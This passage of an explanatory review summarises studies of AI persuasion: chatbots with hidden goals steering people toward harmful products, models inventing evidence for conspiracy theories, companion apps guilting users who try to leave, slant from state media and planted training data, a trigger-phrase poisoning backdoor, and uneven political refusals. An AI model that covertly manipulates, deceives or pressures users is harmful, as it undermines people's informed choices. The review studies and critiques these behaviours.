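5. Compare people's final beliefs and choices with those of the control group. The difference is the model's efficacy.
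6. Check whether people changed more in conversations where the model used more tactics.

If tactics reliably predicted success, a developer could judge how dangerous a model was by reading transcripts instead of running a human trial for every new version.

### Google DeepMind's test of Gemini 3 Pro

Akbulut and colleagues used this design in nine studies, published in March 2026, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health.

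Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, and a computer assigned each of them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. For one of these groups, the model's prompt also included instructions to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, the prompt contained only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The control group turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

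Participants then made choices they believed would cost them money. In the policy studies, they could donate part of a bonus, $3 in the US, to a campaign group that shared their final view. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a $1 bonus on that split. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

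The table gives the share of people who did each thing, calculated from the team's counts. The "switched sides" rows include only people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with goal only | Model told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
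| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model did best in finance, where both versions clearly beat the cards on both outcomes. In policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards and persuaded more people to sign a petition (39% and 40%, against 34% for the cards), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. In health, only the model told to use tactics got significantly more people to switch sides, and neither version had a detectable effect on spending.

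These differences don't prove that people are more gullible about money than about their health. The health cards, which the team presented as focus group reviews, were more persuasive than the cards on the other two subjects, so the model had a stronger baseline to beat. On health, participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The researchers suspect its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its prompt.

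People in different countries responded differently to the tasks. People in India were more likely than people in the UK or the US to make commitments about policy and health, such as signing a petition or paying for a supplement, even though fewer of them strengthened their initial view. But the team combined all three groups in each country for this analysis, including people who saw only cards, so the result does not show that an AI system manipulates people more easily in one country than in another.

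### Why more tactics did not mean more success

To measure propensity, the team had a language model check each of Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- sowing doubt about other people or institutions
- sowing doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

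The evaluation found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies when the prompt asked for such tactics and in 8.8% when it gave only a goal. In the second case, the model used manipulative tactics without being told to, although it was still told to achieve the goal.

The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often in one group as in the other, but it persuaded almost the same share of people in each. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned a group or raised doubts about other people and institutions. None of the tactics was significantly linked to whether people signed petitions or donated.

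One possible reason is that fear and guilt put people off. Alternatively, the model may have resorted to them when a person was already resisting, in which case they didn't cause the failure to persuade. The one-sided arguments that both versions used may also have accounted for most of the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues did not randomly assign individual tactics, so their correlations can't separate these explanations. Health might be an exception, since the model told to use tactics did much better there, but the team did not count tactics in those conversations. Participants also rated that version as more knowledgeable, which could explain its lead.

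The list of tactics leaves out ordinary false claims, which is an important gap. If a chatbot calmly gave Ruth an invented statistic about rents, the grader might record no manipulation, so measuring that kind of influence requires checking facts.

### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI system can mislead people as easily as it can correct them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. A computer then assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software classified 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

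The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers' colleagues had retrained to refuse almost nothing. Its prompt allowed it to invent evidence. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6. These effects did not differ significantly in size, so arguing for the truth had no detectable advantage on average. It did produce more large changes, moving belief by at least 40 points in 16% of people, compared with 7% when the chatbot argued for the theory.

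People also tended to like the misleading chatbot more. They rated its arguments as stronger and its information as newer, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. This might be because the misleading chatbot agreed with something they already partly believed, while the other version challenged them.

OpenAI's safety training made little difference. In the second experiment, the standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points.

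**Requiring accuracy.** In the third experiment, the researchers stopped allowing the same model to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect fell to 4.6 points. Its effect when arguing against them stayed at 11.0 points.

Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. In these, it often began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the remaining conversations, the model's effect was about 64% of what it had been. These figures suggest that weaker arguments explain a little over half of the drop and the model's failure to follow its instructions explains the rest.

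An accuracy rule helps, but it can't stop a model from misleading people with true statements. A chatbot could truthfully tell Ruth that rents rose in a city after it adopted rent control and leave out that they rose faster in neighbouring cities. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would find no false ones.

**Refusals.** The fourth experiment compared four leading models of early 2026, again allowing them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions but lowered belief by 14.0 points. It tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations and argued against the theory in most of the others.

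Among the models that cooperated, false claims made up 41% of Claude's case, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, but Claude had the largest effect. This fits the earlier evidence that inaccurate claims are not what makes a chatbot persuasive. It also means a developer can't count a model's false claims to measure how much it misleads people.

After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI might have used false information. A second chatbot then rebutted each of the AI's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

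The conditions for a correction were close to ideal. It came within minutes, participants had just learned that the chatbot might have misled them, and the correcting model had access to the whole conversation and the first model's secret instructions. Someone misled outside the study would usually have none of these advantages. The study also did not test whether the correction lasted.

Costello and colleagues also asked people in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion of people who would post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by 8.8 points at most, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe.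 Nobody posted anything, but the result suggests that misled users would not automatically mislead others.

### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Many people ask chatbots what to buy or how to deal with a friend. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary problems of this kind. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to respond to emotional problems, such as criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful products included one that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget and one with a continuing subscription.

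Participants rated the options, talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version was set up to help. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option, and the third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics. The table shows how often people's preference shifted to a harmful option, including from one harmful option to another.

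| Type of problem | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

The hidden goal had a large effect and the list of tactics had almost none, much as in DeepMind's policy studies. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal alone is enough to cause harm, but this slightly overstates the result. The version without the list still received points for steering people toward bad options. It also had information about their personality traits and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses before choosing a strategy. A company that merely told its chatbot to recommend its own products might see a smaller effect.

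Most participants did not seem to notice the hidden goal. In the purchase problems, 87% of those who talked to the version with only a hidden goal called it helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Among those whose chatbot also had the list of tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. With fewer than 40 people in each of these groups, that difference could be due to chance. The researchers didn't ask directly about ulterior motives, so more people may have been suspicious.

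In the larger trial of hidden harmful and beneficial goals by Shen and colleagues, participants asked GPT-4o about topics such as investing, loneliness and whether to trust companies with their data. A harmful hidden goal roughly doubled the odds that a person's belief would shift in the harmful direction. Beliefs moved by almost exactly the same amount on average in a smaller repeat with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the result does not seem specific to one model.

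The team then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on all 1,035 conversations, to test whether software could identify the ones that had changed people's minds. The methods' scores had almost no relationship with how far people's views shifted. The highest correlation was 0.14, for a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was. Developers therefore can't use these methods to measure how much influence a model has, though the methods may still correctly identify manipulative replies that readers ignore.

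Asking a model to predict the change directly worked somewhat better. Four models read each conversation and the person's starting rating, then predicted the final rating. Their predictions correlated moderately with the actual changes, but GPT-4o's were off by an average of 14.3 points and the other models' by 15.6 to 16.6. People's ratings moved up or down by an average of about 15.7 points, so predicting no change for everyone would have been off by that much. Only GPT-4o clearly did better. Giving the models each person's demographic details and personality scores noticeably helped only one of them.

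### Influence that nobody asked for

In all the experiments described so far, researchers told the model which side to take. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined what models do without such instructions. It used 40 questions from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complex subjects. Language models played users who continued the conversation in 15 ways, for example by arguing, venting or asking for facts. Five models answered these simulated users, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labelled each answer using a list of 40 persuasive techniques.

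All but three of the models' 7,657 answers contained at least one technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular human replies to the same questions. The models' most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appeared in 68.9% of their answers and 22.6% of the human replies. People more often stirred up negative emotions or described their own experience.

This sounds alarming mainly because the researchers define persuasion so broadly. If Ruth asks whether rent control lowers rents, any answer that gives a reason may count as a logical appeal. Nearly all such appeals would be rational persuasion under the definitions discussed earlier, and an answer without reasons would be worse. Since almost every answer meets the measure, it can't separate good advice from bad. Poungpeth and colleagues note that a message can use a technique without being persuasive.

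In conversations about mental health, 53% of answers contained encouragement, compared with 20% overall. Encouragement may be kind, but it could also reinforce a harmful belief or discourage someone from seeing a doctor. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of answers that invited users to reflect fell by about 18 percentage points, to 3.7%. A fall like that could be a warning sign that an operator has told a chatbot to push one side.

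Companion chatbots are a clearer case of pressure that the user did not ask for. These apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people use them for longer. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps, exchange four messages and then say it was leaving. In 37% of 1,200 goodbyes, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Some replies appealed to guilt about leaving so soon. Others appealed to the fear of missing out, for example by mentioning a selfie and asking whether the user wanted to see it.

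The team also measured how often real people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving. Users did so in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness app, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the same rates held across the companion apps, between 4% and 9% of all conversations would include one of these tactics. Heavy users would encounter these tactics more often, because people were more likely to say goodbye after a long conversation.

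In experiments with 3,300 US adults, manipulative replies increased people's activity in the chat after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. A large multiple is easy to reach because people normally write little after saying goodbye. The extra activity came from curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, so some people may have been writing to object. The tactics also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that measured only conversation length would miss this harm and count the tactics as a success.

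These replies fit most definitions of manipulation better than anything in the spontaneous persuasion audit, because they use guilt or curiosity to overcome a decision the user has already made. The audit of the apps can't show where the tactics came from. A company may have written them into a prompt, training may have rewarded longer conversations, or the model may have imitated emotional farewells in its training text.

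### Mild stakes, consent and automated grading

The experiments establish that many models will mislead people when told to, and that this changes people's beliefs and choices. It is much less certain how often models mislead people without being told to, and how much harm results.

The stakes in these experiments are low, partly because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious losses. This could distort the results in either direction. Someone who will never wear the fitness tracker has little reason to resist bad advice about it, so an experiment may exaggerate the effect. But experiments may also understate it by leaving out the people and situations that cause the most concern. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, and Shen and colleagues avoided extreme subjects such as self-harm.

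Consent has mixed effects too. The consent form in the conspiracy experiments included a warning that information in the study might be inaccurate, yet belief still rose by more than 13 points in the first experiment, so a general warning is evidently weak protection. On the other hand, DeepMind kept participants from leaving the browser window so that they wouldn't look up the invented charities, whereas Ruth could open another tab and check what a chatbot told her.

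Models also did much of the grading. DeepMind's grader was correct on 94.8% of clear examples of the eight tactics, but it matched human labels on only 57.3% of a harder set. On a small sample of the hard cases, human experts agreed with ordinary raters no more often than they would by chance, and with the model only slightly more often. In the study by Shen's team, two trained people chose the same tactic for just 55% of the replies they labelled. Some of the error arises because the concept of a manipulative tactic is vague, for people and models alike.

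Grading errors matter most when a tactic is rare. If a grader wrongly flags 4% of harmless replies, it would produce nearly 40 false alarms in 1,000 replies, which could account for almost half of an 8.8% rate but only about a tenth of a 30.3% rate. The gap between DeepMind's two figures is therefore more trustworthy than the lower figure alone. A developer who wants to know how often a model manipulates people without being told to should have people check a sample of the flagged replies.

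## Tracing how training data and hidden instructions slant a model's answers

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. An ordinary chatbot can also lean to one side when Ruth asks it about rent control, for several possible reasons. The developer may have trained it on text that happens to favour landlords, without anyone intending a slant. Someone outside the company may have published material to influence it. Or the developer may have chosen the slant, through its training decisions or a system prompt. Ruth could get the same answer in all three cases, so an investigator has to examine how the chatbot was trained and instructed.

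In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether governments that control the press at home also influence ChatGPT and Claude through the text those models learn from. Five of their six studies concern China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

### Finding the text in training data

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their full training data, so the team began with CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. To recognise state material in it, they gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call both sources "state-coordinated media".

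Software then searched 189 million Chinese-language pages for five-word sequences that also appeared in state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, overlapped so heavily with one of these articles that copying was likely. Among pages that named particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

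Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state article, and some of those passages were standard official phrases, so a matching page may not be propaganda throughout. Two research assistants checked pairs just above the software's threshold and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news websites. The text had spread to other sites, so a developer that blocked the known ones would still have collected most of it.

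### Checking whether models memorised it

A company could have filtered this text out before training. To check whether this had happened, Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that were especially distinctive of state-coordinated media. They gave commercial models the first ten words of each and counted how often a model produced a near copy of the rest. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic did so for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. By the team's measure, this was not simply because the state phrases were easier to predict.

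Those percentages don't measure how much state text the companies used, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. They also don't measure any effect on opinions, since a model can complete an official slogan and still criticise the government when asked about it.

### Adding the text to a model

The researchers could not retrain ChatGPT, so they used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on three different sets of Chinese documents:

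- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- other web pages from CulturaX

Every version then received the same English-language post-training. GPT-4o compared each retrained version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a version given no extra Chinese text, and judged which were more favourable to the government. If the extra text made no difference, each retrained version's answers should have been judged more favourable about half the time. The answers of the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles were judged more favourable almost 80% of the time.

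After 64,000 training documents, the versions gave different answers about whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, as did the one trained on other web pages. The model trained on unscripted news answered that it was not and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted news described China as a democracy and used the term "people's democracy", a phrase from official rhetoric.

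The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. All three kinds of Chinese text made answers more favourable to the government, so some of the change did not depend on the scripts. But scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with other state-controlled reporting on similar events.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect on a commercial model. The new articles came at the end of Llama's pretraining, and recent text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. In commercial training, similar articles would probably be scattered through far more text. The researchers present the experiment as evidence that the mechanism is plausible, which is a fair description.

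### Comparing answers in two languages

The retrained Llama model changed most when the researchers questioned it in Chinese. If commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test this prediction.

The team put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers, so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which was which. On average, they chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

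With a language model as the judge, the Chinese answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the higher percentage. Systematic mistakes by the judge could distort these figures, but the results hardly changed when the researchers adjusted them using a sample of human labels.

The gap also appeared with questions that real people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese, half were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document. A slant in those texts could reach readers who had never used the chatbot.

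### Extending the audit to 37 countries

To see whether the pattern was limited to China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Text in such a language comes mostly from one country, which gives that country's press a strong influence on what a model can learn from it. Spanish would be a poor test, because Spanish text comes from countries with very different governments and media.

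The team put 4,941 questions about these countries' politics to four models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index. Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between languages.

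This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways. For example, some of their languages may have so little text online that a model gives bland, positive answers by default. The researchers tested for that by asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern did not appear, which suggests it is specific to each country's own politics.

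### What the six studies can establish together

The case depends on combining the studies, because only the Llama experiment changed the training text, and it did not test the commercial models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, acknowledges that no single study could prove the claim.

Two other explanations could account for part of the language gap. People who write in Chinese may be more positive about China for reasons unrelated to the state, and a model would learn that too. The comparison between scripted and unscripted news makes it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. A difference in post-training is harder to rule out. If a company's raters corrected political answers more thoroughly in English than in Chinese, the model's answers could differ between the two languages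 even with balanced pretraining text. Outsiders would need the company's records to check this.

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team reran the memorisation test, the Chinese–English comparison and the country audit on newer ones. Good Authority reports the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers for GPT-5.5, this time in 38 countries. Across current models, the team put the correlation at −0.89. Newer models also completed the state-coordinated phrases much more often than the older ones did.

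The rerun shows that the pattern has persisted through several generations of models. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because it repeats the same comparisons. The evidence that this text can cause a slant still comes from small open models.

The researchers found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence language models. China's government scripted its news as propaganda for human readers, and AI companies collected it because it was free and plentiful. A more favourable answer also may not change the reader's mind, and measuring whether it does takes a separate experiment.

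### How common state media is in other languages

Training data also includes state media from countries other than China. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another large open training collection. Their definition of state media includes both outlets whose content the government controls and independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

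Among the English-language state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled around 2016. From late 2024, the share rose mainly because independent outlets began blocking the programs that collect web pages. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. When a publisher keeps its journalism from AI companies, government-controlled outlets can therefore make up a larger share of the news that remains available.

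The 93% is a share of state media pages, which made up only 0.2% to 0.6% of all English pages in each collection. The researchers also applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count the US government's Voice of America as controlled, although it had been classed as independent until then. With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

State media is much more common in some smaller languages. It supplies 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian, and controlled outlets produce more than half of the state media pages in Uyghur and Belarusian. The figure for Chinese is 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The two figures probably differ mainly because Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight's team also counted passages copied elsewhere. Searching only by web address could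 therefore miss most of the material.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning text

Training data may also lean left or right on domestic politics, even where no government controls the press. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled English documents from the training data of three families of open models and used language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

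Most documents were neutral. On average, about 5.4% of pretraining documents and 2.5% of post-training documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 2.55 times as common as right-leaning ones in pretraining data, and about 4.5 to 6.3 times as common in post-training data. In a test on news articles, the labelling method missed more left-leaning than right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger.

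The team then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, with the models' own answers. The average correlation was 0.88. In OLMo 3, the one family with data available for each stage of training, the model already leaned in the same directions before post-training. This suggests the lean began in pretraining and post-training mostly made it stronger or more consistent.

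A correlation across eight issues is weak evidence of cause, as Ceron and colleagues acknowledge. The positions in the pretraining collections were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between collections. A model's answers would therefore match a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own, so we can't tell from the 0.88 correlation which text produced the lean. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on different political mixtures of text, as Waight's team did with Chinese news.

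An imbalance in the documents also doesn't show that a model's answers are wrong. A developer could train a chatbot on equal numbers of articles for and against rent control, and it could still misstate the evidence.

### When the developer chooses what a model learns

Every developer filters its training data, and some filters have political effects. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about theirs in *TildeOpen LLM*. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion weights, for 34 European languages. Its developers first removed websites blacklisted for spreading propaganda or misinformation. They still found Russian text with strong anti-Western sentiment and propaganda against Ukraine, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 topic groups and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about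 5% of the Russian documents.

The developers' reason is clear, but the filter removes text by topic, whether or not it is true. It could remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with state propaganda about it. The model may then have less information about these subjects from Russian sources, or rely more on sources in other languages. Only testing can show whether that makes its answers more accurate, and other researchers know what to test because the developers described the filter.

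Choices that a developer has not disclosed are much harder to identify. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more favourable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of their prompts. DeepSeek has to follow Chinese regulations, so it is reasonable to suspect deliberate control, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those regulations from that of training on different text.

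A model can also favour one side by refusing to help the other. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes how the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models. The testers made requests from Australia for material criticising governments. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every request for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump.

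These refusals may be a side effect of training a model to respect the law. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal penalties or laws against insulting the monarch, even though the request came from a country where those laws didn't apply. Gemini 3 Flash, also made by Google, refused none of the requests for political material. This suggests that developers can avoid the problem, though it doesn't show that Google intended either result.

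### When someone changes the instructions

The Grok episode of May 2025, described earlier, came instead from a change to the system prompt. The model's training data already included text about South Africa, so an instruction was enough to bring the subject into answers about baseball without further training.

Even without xAI's admission, the pattern would have pointed to an instruction. The behaviour started suddenly and affected many users at once, across unrelated subjects. A slant from training data usually arrives with a new model version and is strongest on the subjects that the slanted text covers. But a developer can also update a model without announcing it, so a sudden change alone does not prove that an instruction was the cause.

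A better test is to send the same questions to the same model without the operator's system prompt, which is often possible through the developer's programming interface. If the slant disappears, the investigator should look at the prompt and any other tools the chatbot uses. If it remains, it probably comes from training. For Ruth's chatbot, this would help show whether a landlords' association wrote a biased prompt or the developer's model already leaned that way.

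"Chosen by the developer" also needs some care here, because by xAI's account someone with access to the prompt changed it without approval. If so, the company did not choose the slant, but it controlled who could edit the prompt and was responsible for checking the edits.

### What planted documents can do

People outside a company can't edit its system prompt, but they can publish text that the company may later collect as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to poison a model at every size tested, even though the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage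 of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model.

The planted documents taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared. Ordinary text rarely contains that phrase, so nothing competes with the planted documents. A few hundred pages meant to change a model's answers about rent control would have to compete with everything else people have written on the subject. The result is a serious warning about hidden triggers, but it provides little evidence about political slant.

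In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) mixed text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, into the pretraining data of five small models. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

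When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the highest share tested, the models favoured the promoted company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than models trained without it. Model size made little difference at this stage. The researchers then post-trained the models on ordinary examples of instructions and good answers. The effect fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model, and to 0.9 and 2.6 points in the two largest.

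Post-training may therefore weaken planted preferences, perhaps more so in larger models. But the largest model in this experiment had only 1.3 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in commercial systems. The slant in Waight's Llama experiment survived post-training, possibly because the model was trained on so many scripted articles so late in its training. Graf and colleagues also measured which statement a model assigned a higher probability, and a chatbot's written answers might show less of the preference, or none.

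### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to plant political material is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian stories in many languages. Some researchers believe its purpose is to get those stories into chatbots. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who makes a broader charge. She wrote that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often with "the primary purpose of infecting the AI models" with false claims.

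The sceptical view is that chatbots repeat such stories mainly when they can find little else. If a user asks about an obscure rumour that reliable outlets have ignored, a chatbot with web search may find only the sites that invented it. Publishing a huge number of articles also doesn't prove that a propagandist is trying to reach chatbots, since the aim might be to appear in search results or to make a story look widely reported.

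Chatbots' errors don't reveal what the publishers intended. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024) audited chatbots' answers about Russia's war in Ukraine. In every language tested, the chatbots struggled with some Kremlin claims, including the claim that the fighting in eastern Ukraine in 2014 was a civil war. The audit links weaker answers in Russian to a greater risk of planted data and to Kremlin pressure for censorship, but a shortage of good sources could also produce poor answers.

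Researchers can make more progress on how the stories get into chatbots' answers. They could ask chatbots about false claims that only the network has covered and about others that reliable outlets have also examined. If the chatbots repeat only the claims found solely on the network, a lack of reliable coverage is the likelier explanation. Researchers could also turn off web search. Claims that then disappear probably came from a retrieved page, while those that remain may be in the model's weights. Proving that the network was built to target chatbots would require other evidence, such as internal documents or testimony.

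Search can affect answers without any change to the model. Li and colleagues had four models consult articles before answering questions about 251 disputed territories. Consulting Wikipedia raised the models' agreement with Wikipedia's account in seven of eight set-ups. Consulting state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 set-ups and raised it in only two. Answers differed most between languages when a model read only English-language articles from the country associated with the question's language. The models were fairly old, so newer ones may be better at weighing a source's interests.

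### Campaigns and advertisers

Election campaigns can influence answers by the same two routes. Strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. This is a planned attempt to influence answers from outside, but it need not be deceptive. If Ruth's council candidate publishes a clear list of housing policies and a chatbot quotes it accurately with a link, Ruth is better informed. This becomes a problem when a campaign disguises its material as independent reporting, or when a chatbot repeats the campaign's claims without citing the source.

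A local campaign is unlikely to change a model's weights much. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a great deal, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is used mostly in one country and has little other text. In a smaller study of official vaccine schedules, they found signs that institutions other than propaganda ministries can have the same influence. A candidate writing in English can repeat a slogan but lacks the other advantages. The campaign has a better chance of influencing a model's answers through web search, especially in a small race that few journalists cover.

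Advertisers can pay the chatbot company directly. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay by a security expert and a data scientist, cites advertising in Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT.

A clearly labelled ad beside an answer doesn't slant the answer. The essay raises the more troubling possibility that a company might take money to recommend a particular airline or favour a political party, but it offers no evidence that any company sells political answers. The hidden-sponsor experiments described earlier show that a chatbot can promote a product without most users noticing, so a buyer who notices nothing may still have been steered.

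Investigators could look for paid influence by asking the same questions many times in the free version and in a paid version without ads. They would have to use the same model and settings in both, since companies often give paying customers a better model. If the free version recommended an advertiser's hotels more often, and the difference appeared when the advertising contract began, payment would be a likely cause. Investigators would have to get the contract's dates and terms from the AI company or the advertiser.

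## Estimating the effect of a slanted chatbot in everyday use

A chatbot with a slant on rent control can affect Ruth's view only if the subject comes up. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people use a slanted chatbot for their own purposes.

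### The eight-week experiment

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with the web search, file uploads and voice mode that people expect from ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. People who already used another chatbot could bring a file describing their preferences so the new one would feel familiar.

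For four weeks everyone used an ordinary version and earned small payments for weekly tasks, such as planning a trip. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. A computer then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people got a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of a universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone.
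- 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

Over the next eight weeks, participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They could talk about whatever they liked.

Under the hidden instruction, if a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot could bring up UBI and add a sentence or two for or against it, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this only once per conversation, and only if there was a natural opening. Software also deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention looked forced.

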